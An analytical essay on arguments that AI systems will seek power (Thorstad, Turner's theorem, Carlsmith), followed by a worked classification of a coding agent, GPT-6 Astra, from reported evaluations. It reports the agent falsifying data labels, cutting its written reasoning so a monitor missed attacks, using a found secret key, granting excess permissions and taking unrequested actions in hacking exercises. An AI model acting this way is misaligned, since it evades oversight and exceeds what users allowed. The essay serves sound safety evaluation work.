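Thorstad objects mainly to the inference that AI systems will pursue power because power is useful. He separates three claims that writers often combine under the name "instrumental convergence".

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
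- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals, so it doesn't by itself establish Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what agents do. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates. The further step to catastrophe is much larger. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad says this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

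He thinks misalignment would have to be severe to lead to catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but have no reason to disempower them. A severely misaligned system might care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed everything else. He accepts that training can produce faulty goals but says that the known examples are nowhere near this severe, and that many involve very simple systems.

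He also argues that language models understand human instructions too well to make the crudest mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what it would do with real power. Many of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so despite recognising that it was outside their task, although their behaviour was very far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

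Thorstad examines one attempt to prove that power-seeking is likely, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem is that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. A simplified case has three possible outcomes: being switched off, staying in room A and staying in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Being switched off is best in two of them and staying on is best in four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most assignments.

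Thorstad replies that an actual agent has only one set of values, and we can't learn which one by counting the other assignments. He illustrates the problem with an imaginary Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If we replace the switched-off state with ten Dreamland states, there are twelve possible outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland for ten-twelfths of the assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents should go to Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do. Power in the theorem also means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could have that kind of power without disempowering anyone, for example by being well placed to save the whales.

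The best reply is that Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as Thorstad states it. That claim is about what a wide range of agents would do. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, and the fifth that their efforts add up to the disempowerment of humanity. No single system has to seek control of the world. If thousands of systems each kept a little more money or access than people intended, and people couldn't get it back, the total might be enough to disempower humanity.

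This reply shows that a catastrophe could happen even if most advanced agents resembled Thorstad, but not that one is likely. Carlsmith's third premise is that it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than systems that will. Establishing that requires evidence about how training affects a system's motives, not just the fact that power is useful. The reply also doesn't explain why people would fail to correct many small seizures of power, though Carlsmith's 2025 essay partly does. He thinks people may be able to prevent any one AI from becoming able to take over alone, but that they would probably rely on other powerful AI systems to do so, and those systems could also go rogue, separately or together. Whether they would depends on their motives and on the options people leave open to them, and an evaluator can't learn either of these from the fact that they are APS systems.

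## A worked classification of one language-model agent

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published detailed test results, and several outside organisations had tested it before release. That is enough public evidence to apply the whole procedure to Astra. The verdicts below cover the September release, and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber would need its own.

### Fixing the entity

The system classified here is Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with web access, security research tools and up to 64 subagents (helpers that work on parts of a task). OpenAI's experts used this set-up for the longest tasks described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The classification has to specify the harness because a different harness can change the results greatly. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

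A single call to the model is too small an entity to explain work that took more than a day, because later calls depended on what earlier ones had found. The entity also has to include the subagents, because OpenAI doesn't report which of them made which discovery. It can exclude the experts, who supervised the work for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

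OpenAI restricts what most users can do with Astra's hacking skills. It says the results in its 1 September announcement reflect access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. Carlsmith's definition concerns what a system can do, so the less restricted version is the right one to judge, even though the default product might fail a test that this version passes.

Much of the evidence about awareness comes from other set-ups, including simulations in which a second AI model generated the tools' replies. Applying it here assumes that Astra behaves similarly in Codex. The verdicts also don't cover "dots", the always-on agents powered by Astra that OpenAI described on 29 September. An agent that keeps running may keep its objectives for longer, so it should be judged separately.

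### Capability

OpenAI rates Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by meeting either of two conditions. OpenAI doesn't say which one Astra met, but its description of Astra's abilities closely matches the first, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

The main evidence is two long tests on widely used software. In one, Astra had to break into a web browser. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in an operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

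These tests are good evidence for the "~fully automate" part of Carlsmith's definition. On a strict reading, the experts helped Astra by telling it that it had attacked the wrong version of the browser, but they didn't tell it how to attack the right one.

It is less clear whether Astra outperforms the best humans. Neither of OpenAI's conditions refers to human performance, and OpenAI reports no contest between Astra and human hackers. The case that it does is inferred from the new flaws Astra found in software that skilled people had already worked hard to secure.

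The designation also does not establish how much power these skills would bring. An attacker has to use a flaw without being caught, and Astra was much worse at this than at finding flaws. OpenAI reports that in short exercises by the security company Irregular, Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, 100% at simulated network attacks and 52% at evasion.

Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

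This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's had web access, up to 64 subagents and as much as 41 hours for one target. Outsiders have therefore confirmed that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in real products, but not that it can do so in hardened ones, as the Critical level requires. OpenAI's own published examples also cover only two hardened targets, and its condition requires "many".

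No other evidence in the documents makes it easier to classify Astra as having advanced capability. The persuasion experiments used models older than Astra, and OpenAI places Astra below even its High level for AI self-improvement. In one test of that ability, Astra had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78%, short of OpenAI's threshold.

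The verdict is that Astra meets the capability condition for hacking, on a lenient reading and with moderate confidence.

### Planning

The browser test is also the best evidence of planning. The official release had protections that the first copy lacked, so repeating the same steps would probably have failed. Astra changed its attack and reached the same result, as we would expect from a planner whose goal was to break into the browser.

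A failed benchmark run gives similar evidence. OpenAI gave Astra the description and fix for a known flaw and asked it to write an attack. Astra couldn't exploit that flaw, so it recalled a different published one and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI says this suggests that memorised material may have inflated the score, which is a fair concern for a test of hacking skill. But Astra also abandoned a method that wasn't working and found another way to reach the same outcome, which a memorised routine alone would not explain.

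Apollo Research came closer to changing an action's consequences while keeping the task the same. In its simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. This suggests that predicted consequences affected its choices. However, the explanation could also have worked as a simple warning not to cheat, so the result is weaker evidence than the browser test.

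Other results show that Astra can complete long tasks, but give less evidence of how it does so. It completed nine of Irregular's ten long hacking scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

Astra meets the planning condition, with high confidence for technical tasks lasting up to a day or two. OpenAI has not published full records of its long tests, so outsiders can't see how the main agent and its subagents divided the planning. They also can't tell whether any of Astra's objectives would outlast the task.

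### Awareness

Astra often recognises that it may be in a test. OpenAI had Astra produce a new final turn for each of 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had given to earlier models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 50.6% when Astra used its maximum reasoning effort.

These figures don't show whether the awareness affected Astra's behaviour. OpenAI looked at this indirectly by excluding the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks, so the awareness it wrote down doesn't explain why it behaved better. Astra may also have suspected it was being evaluated without writing this down, especially since OpenAI's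 *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

An experiment with a monitoring program gives better evidence that Astra's knowledge of its situation can change what it does. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a target planted in a hacking exercise, while a monitor read its reasoning and looked for signs of the attack. At first the monitor caught every successful attack. In other runs, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but couldn't see its tool commands. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor missed many more attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

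Astra might have taken the message as a hint that OpenAI wanted it to avoid the monitor. The effect also didn't appear in every test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions, telling it about the monitor made little difference unless OpenAI also told it to evade detection.

The evidence about power comes from a few coding tasks in which Astra took more access than the user had clearly allowed. When a user asked it to find out why they were getting duplicate notifications, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages as that service. Another user wanted an automatic helper to fix failing code, and Astra gave the helper every available permission. Serious flags like these were rare, at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, though Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In such cases Astra used access as a means to finish its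 task, which puts it at grade 2 for strategic awareness, where a planner takes account of computing resources and its own operation.

There is some evidence for grade 3, which requires plans that take account of the people in control. During simulated hacking exercises by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra often tried to ask the user for permission. But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even in some cases where it had recognised them as automated. OpenAI reports that a clearer instruction about the limits of the exercise cut the number of runs with unrequested actions from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. So Astra's behaviour depended on what it thought it was allowed to do, but this could be ordinary obedience to instructions, which doesn't require predicting how anyone would react.

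In a later report, dated 28 September, AISI found that Astra took unrequested actions in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. These rates don't show whether Astra understood what it would gain. Astra often considered that AISI's earlier exercises might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this had influenced Astra's actions.

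The documents contain no test of grade 4, in which a planner uses a broadly human understanding of money, law and organisations. They also don't report Astra's answers to Carlsmith's two questions about extra computing power and resisting shutdown. On this evidence, Astra partly meets the awareness condition. Confidence is moderate that it reaches grade 2 and low that it reaches grade 3, and there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it reaches grade 4.

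| Property | Verdict | What OpenAI reports | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Met for hacking, moderate confidence | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Irregular confirmed attacks on real products, but none on fully hardened targets |
| Agentic planning | Met, high confidence | Up to 41 hours of work on one target, with a change of method | Irregular found success at long tasks; Apollo found that choices varied with stated consequences |
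| Strategic awareness | Partly met, moderate confidence | Less written reasoning when told of a monitor; some unapproved use of access | Apollo found frequent awareness of tests; AISI could not tell how far suspicion of a simulation affected actions |

Astra may or may not belong to the class, because one property is in doubt and none is clearly missing. The outside evidence is not fully independent, because OpenAI gave the testers access and published many of their findings in its own document. Apollo also had only three days.

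### Changing the entity and the threshold

A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, so the closest thing to a test of the weights alone is to ask for a single answer with no tools, memory or written reasoning. AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems under roughly these conditions and measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. In other words, Astra solved about half the problems that would take people around half an hour, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

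Astra can work out a good deal before it writes anything, but without a scaffold its weights can't run a program or find out whether an attack worked. They therefore fail the capability condition for hacking, and nobody has shown that, in a single answer, they can outperform the best humans at any other task that confers power.

We can't tell whether Astra's weights plan by themselves. The chess experiments showed that networks can look ahead without writing anything down, but a mathematical answer doesn't show whether Astra was choosing between actions. Longer plans probably depend on the text it writes. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while writing code, and chose problems that needed at least 1,000 tokens of output. A monitor that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions caught it every time. If Astra can't hide reasoning of that length, it is unlikely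 to hold a plan for a 12-hour attack in its weights alone.

The other change is to keep the same agent but take "the best humans" to mean the best teams of security experts, using their usual tools on the same targets for the same length of time. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the capability verdict becomes "cannot be told". Irregular's unsolved challenges don't show that Astra fails, because the best human teams might not solve them either.

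| | Agent, lenient reading | Weights alone | Agent compared with the best teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Met | Not met | Cannot be told |
| Agentic planning | Met | Cannot be told | Met |
| Strategic awareness | Partly met | Cannot be told | Partly met |
| APS system? | Uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |

Carlsmith's stricter threshold, which covers roughly all tasks, would exclude the agent too, since Astra doesn't reach even OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement.

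### Carlsmith's remark and the sceptical case

In February 2025 Carlsmith wrote that existing agents already met many of his conditions on agency and motivation. Astra carried out plans for far longer than a single conversation, which supports his claim about agency. Carlsmith was less sure whether agents considered rogue options, and the new evidence on this is conflicting.

OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises, with a tempting target nearby but outside the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about finding other agents to contact, compared with under 4% for Astra. On these tests, Astra seems much less inclined to consider such options. AISI's later rates suggest the opposite, but the two organisations tested different temptations.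 OpenAI also warns that a rate of zero in its exercise doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

The strongest sceptical reading we found is based on Irregular's results, although Irregular describes them as a sharp increase in capability. A sceptic could accept that Astra finds flaws quickly but doubt that this would bring it significant power, because it failed against fully hardened targets and succeeded at evasion only about half the time. On this reading, Astra only partly meets the capability condition, and two of the three properties are in doubt.

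The best reply is OpenAI's successful attack on the official release of a hardened browser. But OpenAI staff supervised and judged that test. The company has also withheld the browser's name and the details of the attack to protect systems that may still be vulnerable. An outside tester could check the claim by giving Astra the same harness, the same number of subagents and 41 hours with a fully hardened target.
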